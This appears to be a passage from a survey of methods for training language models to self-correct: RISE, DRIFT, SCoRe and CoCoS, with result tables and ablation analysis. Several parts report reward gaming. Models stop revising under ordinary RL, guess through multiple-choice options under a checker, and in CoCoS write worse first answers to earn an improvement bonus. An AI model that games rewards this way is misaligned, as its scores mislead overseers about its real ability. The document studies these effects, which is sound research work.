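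They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B on CodeActInstruct and about 69,000 general conversations. Their main ablation removes the whole dataset:

| Model and training data | MINT, training domains | MINT, other domains | MiniWoB++ (computer tasks) | ScienceWorld (science simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, conversations only | 17.0 | 15.5 | 36.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA-2, with CodeActInstruct | 51.3 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 17.6 |
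| Mistral, conversations only | 32.9 | 23.0 | 47.8 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, with CodeActInstruct | 57.4 | 32.4 | 46.2 | 15.9 |

Training on the dataset added 24 to 34 points on MINT tasks from domains it covered, but 5 to 9 on the others. On the last two tests, where the model acts in text instead of code, training added almost nothing or lowered the score. The Mistral version scored 57.4% in the familiar domains, compared with 33.9% for GPT-3.5, one of its teachers, but elsewhere it scored 32.4% to GPT-3.5's 38.2%. Most of the improvement was therefore on the kinds of task the models had trained on. No ablation compares training on exchanges with repairs to training on exchanges without them, so the smaller gain on other tasks could come from learning to correct errors or from practice at acting through code.

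### Learning from another model's mistakes

A model can learn a routine from a recorded repair, such as reading the error message, finding the faulty line and running the code again. Ordinary training data contains few such repairs. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in five ordinary SFT and preference datasets and found a median of zero per example, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections of reasoning-model output. After DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on about 600,000 reasoning traces, their blind spot was 84.1% smaller than before.

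Imitating recorded dialogues can also teach a model the mistakes in them. Wang and colleagues trained on every model response in a dialogue, so the model was trained to produce the faulty first program as well as its repair. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) avoids this by keeping the faulty steps in the context but excluding them from the loss.

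A harder problem is that the recorded errors differ from the student's own. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes how this mismatch grows over a long exchange, because each response depends on everything before it. In one software task, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, a situation that recordings of a competent expert are unlikely to contain. The paper's remedy is to let the student start and have the expert take over at a random turn. *ReTerm* (2026) uses a similar method for command-line tasks, with roughly 10,000 recoveries that a stronger model completed from the student's failures.

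Even well-chosen repairs may teach a model to attempt corrections more often without getting better at them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested this within single responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that began off-topic, acknowledged the error and then answered properly, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the corrected part. The researchers then pushed the model off-topic by altering its internal activations. Training on more corrections made it try again more often, but the share of these attempts that improved the answer stayed the same.

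*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found a similar gap in mathematics. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections written with access to the solution. The models became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but were less accurate when continuing from an error than with the standard training that the corrections replaced. The pilot held out only 25 and 20 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

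### Isolating the critique and the repair

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the ablation missing from the 2024 papers. Gemma 4 31B, which could see the reference actions and grading criteria, reviewed every action in exchanges collected from four student models of different sizes. For each mistake it wrote a critique, for example that the agent had skipped a check that company policy required, and then a corrected action. The tasks were customer service in τ²-bench's airline and retail domains, and purchases in WebShop, a simulated online store.

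Zeng and colleagues kept the exchanges and annotations fixed and changed only what the student learned to write after a mistake. The figures are success rates on held-out tasks, averaged over the four students.

| Training on mistaken turns | τ²-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Corrected action, mistake removed | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Corrected action, mistake left in context | 52.7 | 52.2 |
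| Critique only | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1 | 62.0 |

Leaving the mistake in context made little difference, but training on the critique clearly helped. Training on critiques alone beat training on corrected actions alone for every student in both environments, by 5.0 points on average. That average includes a 17.7-point gap for one model on WebShop, and without that model's result it is about 3 points. Gemma 4 31B also improved when it reviewed its own exchanges with access to the answers, from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop.

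Here too, hiding the reference information from the critic lowered success on τ²-bench, by 7.5 points on average for the three smaller students. Two of them then did worse than when a reviewer that had seen the answers gave them only corrected actions.

After training to imitate whole exchanges recorded from an expert, Gemma 4 31B, the three smaller students fell from their untrained WebShop scores to between 15.0% and 19.1%. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. On τ²-bench, however, the same kind of training beat critique training for two of the three.

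No one critiques the student during these tests, and Zeng and colleagues did not measure how well it recovers after an error. The critiques made the agents better at the task, but the agents may have made fewer mistakes rather than become better at correcting them.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents that operate desktop applications recover from errors. Hu and colleagues took failed runs by six agents, located the step that caused each failure, and cut the run off up to 25 steps later. To build the training set, they had the student model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continue from these points with hints about the error. A checker kept only successful continuations, and a teacher model supplied one where Qwen found none. They then deleted the hints, so the 8,577 training examples show a model noticing and repairing an error without a warning. Many of the errors come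 from other models, but the student produced most of the repairs itself, with the help of the hints.

After training, Qwen noticed 35.2% of inherited errors on new tasks, up from 19.9%, but still missed almost two thirds. When it took over a failed run, its average score for meeting the task's requirements rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. The share of runs solved within three tries from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on MyPCBench, whose tasks were used to build the training set, and from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a separate benchmark. All of these results are for computer use.

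Errors that happen to occur in successful recordings seem to be much less useful. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest and longest successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same command-line tasks. The longest runs had more turns with errors (3.8 versus 2.7), but Qwen3-32B scored 12.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on them and 13.9% after training on the shortest. The long runs may have been worse in other ways, and the test measured task success rather than recovery from errors.

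Training on DeepSeek-V3.2's runs also worked better than training on runs from three models that scored higher on the benchmark, even when Yang and colleagues kept only runs without error messages. They attribute this to DeepSeek-V3.2's tendency to inspect files before changing them. When they excluded these inspections from the loss, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Excluding the same number of turns at random lowered it to 19.1%.

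## RISE: improved versions of the model's own attempts

A model trained on recorded dialogues often learns to repair errors that it would not make itself. Qu and colleagues designed RISE (Recursive Introspection) to avoid this. RISE takes failed attempts from the model being trained and adds a better response to each. The model is then trained in a few large rounds, much as in SFT.

### One round of training

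Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Models of this size often ignored the required format when revising, so Qu and colleagues usually began with SFT on multi-turn exchanges from a stronger model, a stage they call knowledge boosting. Each round, or iteration, then has three steps:

1. The current model attempts every training problem once in the first iteration and up to twice in the second. After a wrong answer, it receives a message that the answer is incorrect, followed by the problem again.
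2. If all its attempts fail, a better response completes the exchange. In the *distillation* variant, GPT-3.5 reads the exchange and writes five responses, and a checker picks the best. In the *self-distillation* variant, the model itself writes 16 candidates.
3. Qu and colleagues train the original model again on the data from all iterations so far. The failed attempts stay in the data with lower weights.

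In one GSM8K problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. After two iterations of RISE, Llama-2-7B still got its first attempt wrong. It added 4 points instead of 25%, which gave 8 points for the second period and a total of 12. On its second attempt, it added 1 point, which gave 5 for the second period and the correct total of 9.

The improved response always follows the failed attempts in the training text, so the model learns to produce it as a revision. A later method, RLTF, also trains the model to produce improved answers on its first attempt.

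### Weighting the responses

RISE uses *reward-weighted regression*, which approximates RL by giving each SFT example a weight based on its reward. It maximises

E[ Σₜ log *π*(*ỹ*ₜ | *s*ₜ) · exp(*r*ₜ / *τ*) ]

Here *ỹ*ₜ is the response in the training data at turn *t*, *s*ₜ is the problem together with all earlier attempts and feedback, and *r*ₜ is the reward. Training raises the log-probability of every response, but more so for responses with higher rewards. A smaller temperature *τ* increases this difference between right and wrong answers.

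With these weights, easy problems dominated training because more of their attempts were right. Qu and colleagues therefore subtract from each attempt's weight the average weight of all attempts at the same problem. Suppose *τ* = 1 and the data contain four attempts at each of two problems, with three right on the easy problem and one right on the hard one. A right answer starts with a weight of *e*¹ = 2.72 and a wrong one with *e*⁰ = 1. The averages are (3 × 2.72 + 1) / 4 = 2.29 for the easy problem and (2.72 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 1.43 for the hard one.

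| Problem | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.72 − 2.29 = 0.43 | 1 − 2.29 = −1.29 |
| Hard | 2.72 − 1.43 = 1.29 | 1 − 1.43 = −0.43 |

Before centring, the easy problem's right answers had three times the total weight of the hard problem's. After it, both totals are 1.29, and a problem that the model always solves has no effect. Qu and colleagues describe the centring in words, without a formula. If they instead subtracted the average reward before taking the exponential, as advantage-weighted regression does, all weights would stay positive, but the hard problem's right answer would still have more weight than each of the easy problem's (2.12 against 1.28).

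### Stopping at a right answer or voting

Qu and colleagues score models over up to five turns in two ways. The *checker score* is measured when the exchange stops at the first right answer, and the *vote score* uses the majority answer from all five attempts.

Suppose the right answer is 9 and the model would answer 12, 9, 12, 12 and 9 over five turns. The checker stops the exchange at the second attempt, so the problem counts as solved. In a vote over all five answers, 12 wins three to two, so the problem counts as failed. The checker score can't fall as turns are added, even if the model is only guessing. After two iterations, Llama-2-7B scored 55.0% on GSM8K with the vote and 68.4% with the checker. This difference comes entirely from the test procedure.

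The vote score can also rise without any correction, because voting would help even a model that ignored the feedback and wrote a fresh answer each time. A fairer baseline is a *parallel vote* over five independent first answers. For the checker score, the equivalent baseline is the share of problems on which at least one of five independent answers is right.

Voting can also hide cases where the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In one exchange, the model correctly answered 25 and was told it was wrong. It repeated 25, switched to 35, and then answered 25 twice more, so the vote still produced the right answer.

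### Gains over five turns

All figures are percentages of test problems solved. The RISE rows use GPT-3.5's improved responses unless marked as self-distilled.

| Test and model | First answer | Parallel vote | Five-turn vote | Five turns with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: Llama-2-7B, untrained | 10.5 | 22.8 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| after boosting | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 55.5 |
| RISE, iteration 1 | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 63.9 |
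| RISE, iteration 2 | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K: Mistral-7B, untrained | 33.7 | 49.4 | 39.0 | 46.9 |
| RISE, iteration 1 | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| RISE, self-distilled | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K: Llama-3-8B, untrained | 45.3 | 69.7 | 52.5 | 61.0 |
| RISE, self-distilled | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| MATH: Llama-2-7B, untrained | 1.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| RISE, iteration 2 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 19.8 |
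| MATH: Mistral-7B, untrained | 7.5 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| RISE, iteration 1 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 18.4 | 29.7 |

With GPT-3.5's help, Llama-2's five-turn vote was 17.7 points more accurate than its first answer on GSM8K and 4.6 points more accurate on MATH. For Mistral, the gains were 23.9 and 11.7 points. Most of the improvement in Llama-2's first answers came from boosting. The two iterations after boosting raised the accuracy of the first answer by only 4.4 points but that of the five-turn vote by 15.8, so they mainly changed the later attempts.

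Self-distillation, by contrast, mostly taught the models to give better first answers. Llama-3's first answers improved by 20.3 points, but its gain over five turns rose only from 7.2 points to 8.2. Mistral's gain over five turns fell from 5.3 points to 2.7. (Qu and colleagues print 6.6 instead of 2.7, but that does not match their own scores.) They had enough computing power for only one iteration of self-distillation and expected more to help. Kumar and colleagues later found that supervised methods in general gave small gains when the second attempt had no outside feedback.

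With GPT-3.5's help, RISE beat a parallel vote over the same number of responses on GSM8K, by 4.0 points for Llama-2 and 8.6 for Mistral. On MATH, Llama-2 tied and Mistral led by 8.9 points, partly because training had lowered the accuracy of Mistral's parallel vote from 13.0% to 9.5%. Both self-distilled models did better with a parallel vote. Qu and colleagues also extended the GSM8K test to ten turns. Llama-2's sequential vote was about level with its parallel vote after one iteration (57.8% to 57.6%) and ahead after two (60.3% to 57.2%).

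These comparisons keep the model fixed, but Qu and colleagues also point out that Mistral with RISE beat Eurus-7B-SFT, the single-turn mathematics model from UltraInteract, by 59.2% to 47.9% over five turns on GSM8K. However, Eurus scored 66.3% when it voted over five parallel responses instead. Its vote also beat Mistral with RISE on MATH, by 19.8% to 18.4%. A user who could generate five responses would therefore have got better results on both benchmarks from Eurus without any revision.

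RISE's training data include examples of wrong answers being corrected, but none that start from a right answer. Even so, after one iteration, Llama-2 changed 12.3% of its right answers to wrong ones on the next turn early in the exchange, and only 3.9% late in it. Adding examples in which the model repeats a right answer lowered the accuracy of a vote over five turns from 50.7% to 46.2%. Accuracy rose slightly, to 51.1%, when the added examples instead gave a second right answer that was written differently.

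### Whose mistakes the model needs

The boosting stage trains the model to imitate another model's multi-turn data, so its results show how well that imitation works. After this stage, Llama-2 gained 6.3 points over five turns on GSM8K but did not improve on MATH. In an ablation on GSM8K, training on data built on the model's own attempts worked better than training on expert data alone.

Keeping the failed attempts in context during training was important. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the correct GPT-3.5 responses as single-turn answers, its five-turn vote reached only 34.0%. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving the mistake in context made little difference, but they measured success on the whole task rather than revision after an error.

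Training on another model's mistakes can also work, which weakens the claim that correction data must come from the model being trained. Mistral reached 62.7% on GSM8K after training on exchanges that began with Llama-2's failures, compared with 59.2% when they began with its own. Llama-2 did worse with Mistral's failures (45.2%) than with its own (50.7%). The loss was in its first answers, which were 27.1% correct rather than 35.6%, while its gain over five turns was larger, at 18.1 points rather than 15.1. Qu and colleagues suggest that a weak model's errors are more informative and a strong model's are harder to learn from.

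### Tests on other problems

Qu and colleagues tested Llama-2 after one iteration on datasets it had not trained on, including SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | First answer | Five-turn vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GSM8K | 19.3 | 32.6 |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| MATH | SVAMP | 30.1 | 31.4 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The RISE paper concludes that its method can teach a procedure that generalises beyond the training problems, but the evidence is mixed. Two of the four gains are substantial and one is close to zero. The fourth, 1.3 points when the model is trained on MATH and tested on SVAMP, equals the untrained model's gain. The tests don't compare RISE with a vote over answers sampled in parallel, which might have produced gains of the same size. All four tests are also limited to mathematics.

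Llama-2, trained for two iterations, did worse when Qu and colleagues replaced the plain retry message used in training with a request to look for its error, describe it and then rewrite the solution. Its GSM8K vote score fell from 37.3% to 33.3% over three turns. What it had learned seems to have depended heavily on the original message.

RISE also helped on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. After one iteration of RISE, Llama-2 improved from 27.0% to 34.0% over five turns, compared with 32.0% for a parallel vote. Qu and colleagues don't expect RISE to help with factual questions when the model lacks the knowledge, and they warn that further attempts could encourage the model to make things up.

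### DRIFT: reweighting stored exchanges

Online RL for correction takes a lot of compute because every update needs new exchanges from the current model. A five-turn exchange can take five responses, which the model must write one after another, each with a longer history to read. When the exchanges involve tools or simulated environments, the hardware also has to handle very different kinds of work, which *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists as reading prompts, generating text, running environments on ordinary processors, and calculating rewards in bursts.

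Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, move all the sampling to the start. A fixed *reference policy*, the model before training, attempts each problem in 16 separate exchanges of up to five turns. Every wrong answer gets the same reply, "Incorrect. Please think again." An exchange *h* that ends after *L* turns with *E* different answers receives the return

*R*(*h*) = 0.9^(*L*−1) if the last answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 · (1 − *E*/*L*)

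This favours early success and penalises repeated answers. DRIFT then converts the return into a weight relative to the other exchanges on the same problem:

*w*(*h*) = exp(*R*(*h*)/*β*) / average of exp(*R*/*β*) over the 16 exchanges, with *β* = 0.1

Suppose four exchanges succeed at the first attempt, four succeed at the second with a new answer, and eight fail with five different answers each. The returns are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the weights are about 2.92, 1.08 and 0.0001. The failures contribute almost nothing, and a correct first answer counts 2.7 times as much as a correct second one.

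The formula comes from a standard RL objective, the expected return minus *β* times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the new policy and the reference. The policy that maximises this objective gives each exchange its reference probability times exp(*R*/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Weighted SFT on stored exchanges approximates this solution without sampling from the new policy.

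Weighted SFT only approximates RL. It minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and the two are guaranteed to have the same optimum only if the model can represent the ideal solution exactly. DRIFT trains only on the last response of each exchange, because the checker has rejected all the earlier ones. In a test on 500 MATH problems, applying the weight to every turn gave lower accuracy.

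Mu and colleagues trained on MATH-style problems and compared DRIFT with several alternatives, including UFO, an online RL method with five-turn exchanges, and SCoRe, the two-attempt method of Kumar and colleagues. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, all run with five turns and a checker.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Multiple choice | All six |
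|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 34.8 | 57.9 | 46.4 |
| unweighted SFT | 46.7 | 63.2 | 54.9 |
| SCoRe | 46.9 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| UFO | 48.5 | 71.8 | 60.2 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.3 | 63.8 | 48.1 |
| unweighted SFT | 36.2 | 63.8 | 50.0 |
| SCoRe | 38.0 | 67.8 | 52.9 |
| UFO | 39.9 | 72.3 | 56.1 |
| DRIFT | 41.2 | 70.1 | 55.6 |

DRIFT roughly matched UFO, and did so again on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 68.3% to UFO's 67.9%. As Mu and colleagues allowed more turns, DRIFT's training time, including the initial sampling, grew only slightly, while UFO's grew steeply.

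The advantage over SFT is harder to interpret because the unweighted SFT version gives every stored exchange a weight of 1, including those that end in a wrong answer. In Mu and colleagues' count for 16 exchanges per problem, 73.9% succeeded, so about a quarter of the SFT targets would be wrong. They did not test SFT on only the successful five-turn exchanges, weighted equally.

Guessing, rather than transfer from mathematics to other subjects, could explain much of the gain on multiple-choice tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, so a model with five attempts and a checker would score 100% without knowing any science if it never repeated an option. DRIFT's return directly rewards new answers, and removing that reward lowered the GPQA score by 5.2 points, the largest drop on any test. With DRIFT, Llama gained 15.2 points on GPQA but only 0.6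 on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options.

Mu and colleagues recognise this problem in UFO. On one chemistry question, a UFO-trained model answered B, A, B, D and finally C, giving the same reasoning each time. They argue that DRIFT avoids such loops, but the DRIFT model happened to pick C on its first attempt at that question, using faulty chemistry, so it never had to revise.

The 500 MATH problems provide better evidence of correction because their answers are hard to guess. The DRIFT-trained Qwen2.5-3B solved 38.6% on the first attempt and 58.2% within five attempts, so it went on to solve about a third of the problems it first missed. Rewording the negative feedback made little difference, which suggests that the model depended less on its training prompt than RISE appears to have done.

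### What stored data leave out

DRIFT can only strengthen corrections that the reference policy has already produced. Sampling new exchanges halfway through training, with the same total number of updates, raised Qwen2.5-3B's average from 60.5% to 61.2%.

A single weight for a whole exchange also ignores differences between its turns. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) learns each exchange's weight during training instead of setting it by formula. The learned weights beat equal weights in three environments, most clearly when data were scarce, but they still can't distinguish the useful turns in a partly successful exchange. *REVES* (2026) takes near misses from exchanges that ended in success and turns each into a separate revision problem, so the reward applies to a single response.

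Offline training can also prepare a model for online RL. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2.3 points higher after 100 updates of DRIFT followed by 100 of UFO than after 200 updates of UFO alone. Using unweighted SFT instead of DRIFT for the first 100 updates gave no improvement over UFO alone.

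## SCoRe: a second attempt without outside feedback

In RISE, the large gains depended on GPT-3.5's improved responses, and models that trained on their own improved responses mostly learned to give better first answers. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a model to learn intrinsic self-correction from its own responses alone. Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), trains a model on two-attempt exchanges, with a fixed message between the attempts that the solution might contain an error. They developed it after supervised fine-tuning and ordinary RL had both failed at the task.

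### Two failures of supervised fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues sampled two-attempt exchanges from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and built training data from them in two ways. *STaR*, an existing method for training a model on its own successes, keeps only the exchanges in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. *Pair-SFT* pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. An extended version of each dataset adds exchanges in which both answers are right, to teach the model not to change right answers.

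The table gives percentages of 500 test problems. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are the two parts of the correction gain.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

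Every exchange in the basic STaR data starts with a wrong answer, and the model trained on it changed a right answer to a wrong one on nearly a fifth of all problems. Adding exchanges in which both answers are right cut this to 2.2% but also halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed. Pair-SFT did better than no training mainly because it spoiled fewer right answers. With the right-to-right exchanges added, it didn't fix or spoil any answers on the 500 problems.

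That last result is a clear example of behaviour collapse. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models revised overall by counting the edits needed to turn each first response into the second and dividing by the combined length of the two. Before fine-tuning, Gemini sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, but after STaR or Pair-SFT it often made no edits.

The fine-tuned models also had trouble correcting their own mistakes. The errors in the training data come from the model before training, and training changes which errors it makes. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*. During Pair-SFT, Kumar and colleagues tracked how often the model corrected wrong first answers written by the starting model, and how often it corrected those it wrote itself as training went on. The correction rate rose on the starting model's answers, even for problems outside the training set, but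 fell substantially on the model's own.

The programming results showed a similar split. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and had it repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Pair-SFT raised the share it repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Distribution shift may not fully explain this difference, because every PaLM 2 program was faulty, so the model could not lose accuracy by breaking correct ones.

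### Why ordinary RL stopped revising

On-policy data address distribution shift because the model practises on the errors it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried standard multi-turn RL, rewarding only the second attempt. Accuracy on both attempts rose by the same amount, although this reward should have widened the gap between them. The model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

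Their explanation is that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. Suppose there are 1,000 training problems. One model gets 600 right at first and corrects another 300 on its second attempt. Another learns to get 900 right at first and then repeats every answer. Both end with 900 correct answers, so they earn the same reward for their second attempts, but only the first model can recover from a wrong first answer on new problems. Kumar and colleagues compare this to memorisation, because a large model can learn the answers to its training problems directly without needing a general procedure for finding errors.

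The starting model's poor revisions probably made the incentive to repeat the first answer even stronger. When Gemini revised its answers, it spoiled more than three correct ones for every wrong one it fixed. Early in training, repeating the first answer would therefore have received a higher reward than continuing to revise in the same way.

### Two stages of training

Stage I of SCoRe trains the second attempt while keeping the first almost unchanged. It maximises

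E[ *r*(*y*₂) − *β*₂ · KL( *π*( · | *x*₁) ‖ *π*₀( · | *x*₁) ) ]

where *x*₁ is the problem, *y*₂ is the second response, *π*₀ is the starting model, and *r* is the usual reward of 1 or 0. The KL term makes it costly for the model's first responses to move away from those of the starting model. Kumar and colleagues set its weight *β*₂ to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applies to both attempts throughout training.

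Under this objective, the model can't gain much by improving its first answer and repeating it. It has to write better second answers while its first answers stay about the same. This stage gives up some accuracy, because better first answers would normally improve the second attempt too. But it produces a model whose second answers differ from its first, and Stage II starts from that model.

Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them:

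E[ *r*(*y*₁) + *r*(*y*₂) + *α* · (*r*(*y*₂) − *r*(*y*₁)) ], minus the weak KL penalty on each attempt

With *α* = 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used for both subjects, the second attempt earns the following rewards:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Basic reward | Bonus | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
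| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt still receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the bonus also counted toward the first attempt, the model could learn to get the first answer wrong because doing so would increase its reward.

On average, the bonus pushes the model in the same direction as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. This suggests a simpler reading than the one Kumar and colleagues give, which is that the bonus emphasises changes between right and wrong and heavily penalises spoiling a right answer. The first attempt is already fixed when the model writes its second. If the first was wrong, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one (11 against 0). If the first was right, the difference is again 11 points (1 against −10). Without the bonus, it would be 1 point in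 both cases. The bonus therefore gives the second attempt far more weight than the first, and more weight relative to the KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe without the bonus but not with a plain multiplier in its place.

They also tried crediting the first attempt with the later reward, discounted by a factor of 0.8, with *α* = 1. That version collapsed in the same way as ordinary RL.

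### Results on mathematics and code

SCoRe produced a clear gain from self-correction in both math and coding. The table gives percentages of test problems for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
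| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

In one HumanEval problem, the model had to count the even and odd digits of a number. Its first program failed on negative numbers because it tried to read the minus sign as a digit. The model then received the standard message, with no test result or error message showing the problem, and added a step that takes the absolute value first.

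SCoRe raised the accuracy gain from first to second attempt on MATH from −11.2 points to 4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of this, 14.4 points come from spoiling fewer right answers (15.8% before training, 1.4% after) and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones (4.6% before, 5.8% after). *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates confidence in right answers from the ability to critique wrong ones, and on MATH SCoRe mostly improved confidence. The count of fixes slightly understates its progress in critique, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix. It fixed 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training.

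On HumanEval, by contrast, the gain grew by 9.2 points, of which 7.3 came from more fixes and only 1.9 from fewer spoiled answers. The model fixed about 32% of its wrong programs, up from 17%. This is better evidence of learning to correct errors, although 7.3 points on this test is only 12 problems. Neither result shows that the skill transfers far, because the MATH model was trained and tested on problems from the same collection, and MBPP and HumanEval both consist of short Python functions.

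Someone who used to rely on the starting model's first answer would see a different improvement on MATH, from 52.6% to 64.4%. Better first answers account for 7.4 of these 11.8 points and revision for 4.4. Kumar and colleagues also ran RL on single attempts, without any practice at revising, and it did even better on the first answer. Their other ablations each change one part of the method:

| Training on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
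|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 4.4 |
| RL on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | 2.6 |
| SCoRe with STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | 2.2 |

RL on single attempts taught the model to answer well but not to review its answers. Still, that model's first answer was only 2.6 points less accurate than SCoRe's second, and it took one response instead of two. Removing either Stage I or the bonus roughly halved the correction gain. Each percentage point is five problems, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little.

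The response spent on a second attempt could instead be another independent answer in a majority vote. With 32 responses per problem, voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. This is an advance on RISE, whose self-distilled models did worse with revision than with a parallel vote. But the comparison doesn't show that SCoRe is the best use of training, because a vote over 32 answers from the model trained on single attempts might have done even better.

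Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe on only one round of correction because their computing infrastructure was limited. When the model made ten attempts at MATH problems, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They suggest that each revision takes the model further from the kind of exchange it trained on. SCoRe still did better over many attempts than the starting model, which never beat its own first attempt, and Pair-SFT, which did not improve after its second.

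### What the starting model needs

SCoRe's first stage assumes that a model's second answer can change while its first stays the same. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that this fails for models with around a billion parameters. When they ran Stage I on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the KL penalty on the first attempt exploded and the reward fell to zero. They traced this to the model nearly copying its first answer. When the second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Any update that changed the second answer therefore changed the first one too, and the penalty counteracted both changes. To check this explanation, they first fine-tuned Qwen to write second answers that differed from its first, and Stage I then ran without collapsing.

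Their own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty on the first attempt. It scores each program by the share of tests it passes, so that partial progress counts, and rewards the whole exchange with

*R* = 0.5 · *r*₁ + (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

This reward is 1 for a complete repair and 0.5 for two right answers, which leaves some incentive to make errors in the first answer. When Cho and colleagues lowered the weight on *r*₁ from 0.5 to 0, the models started to write worse first programs.

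After training on MBPP, Qwen scored 45.0% on its first attempt at that dataset and 54.2% on its second. It corrected 11.0% of the problems and turned 1.8% from right to wrong. With CoCoS, two other small models also scored higher on their second attempt, and all three models did so on two datasets outside the training data. But for two of the models, the gain was much smaller on those datasets. Qwen's fell from 9.2 points on MBPP to 3.0 on HumanEval and 5.9 on ODEX, another set of Python problems. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's fell from 12.2 points to 2.4 and 5.2. Some of the MBPP corrections may be specific to that dataset. In one example, the first program was sound but its function name didn't match the tests, and the revision only changed the name. HumanEval gives the function name in the problem.

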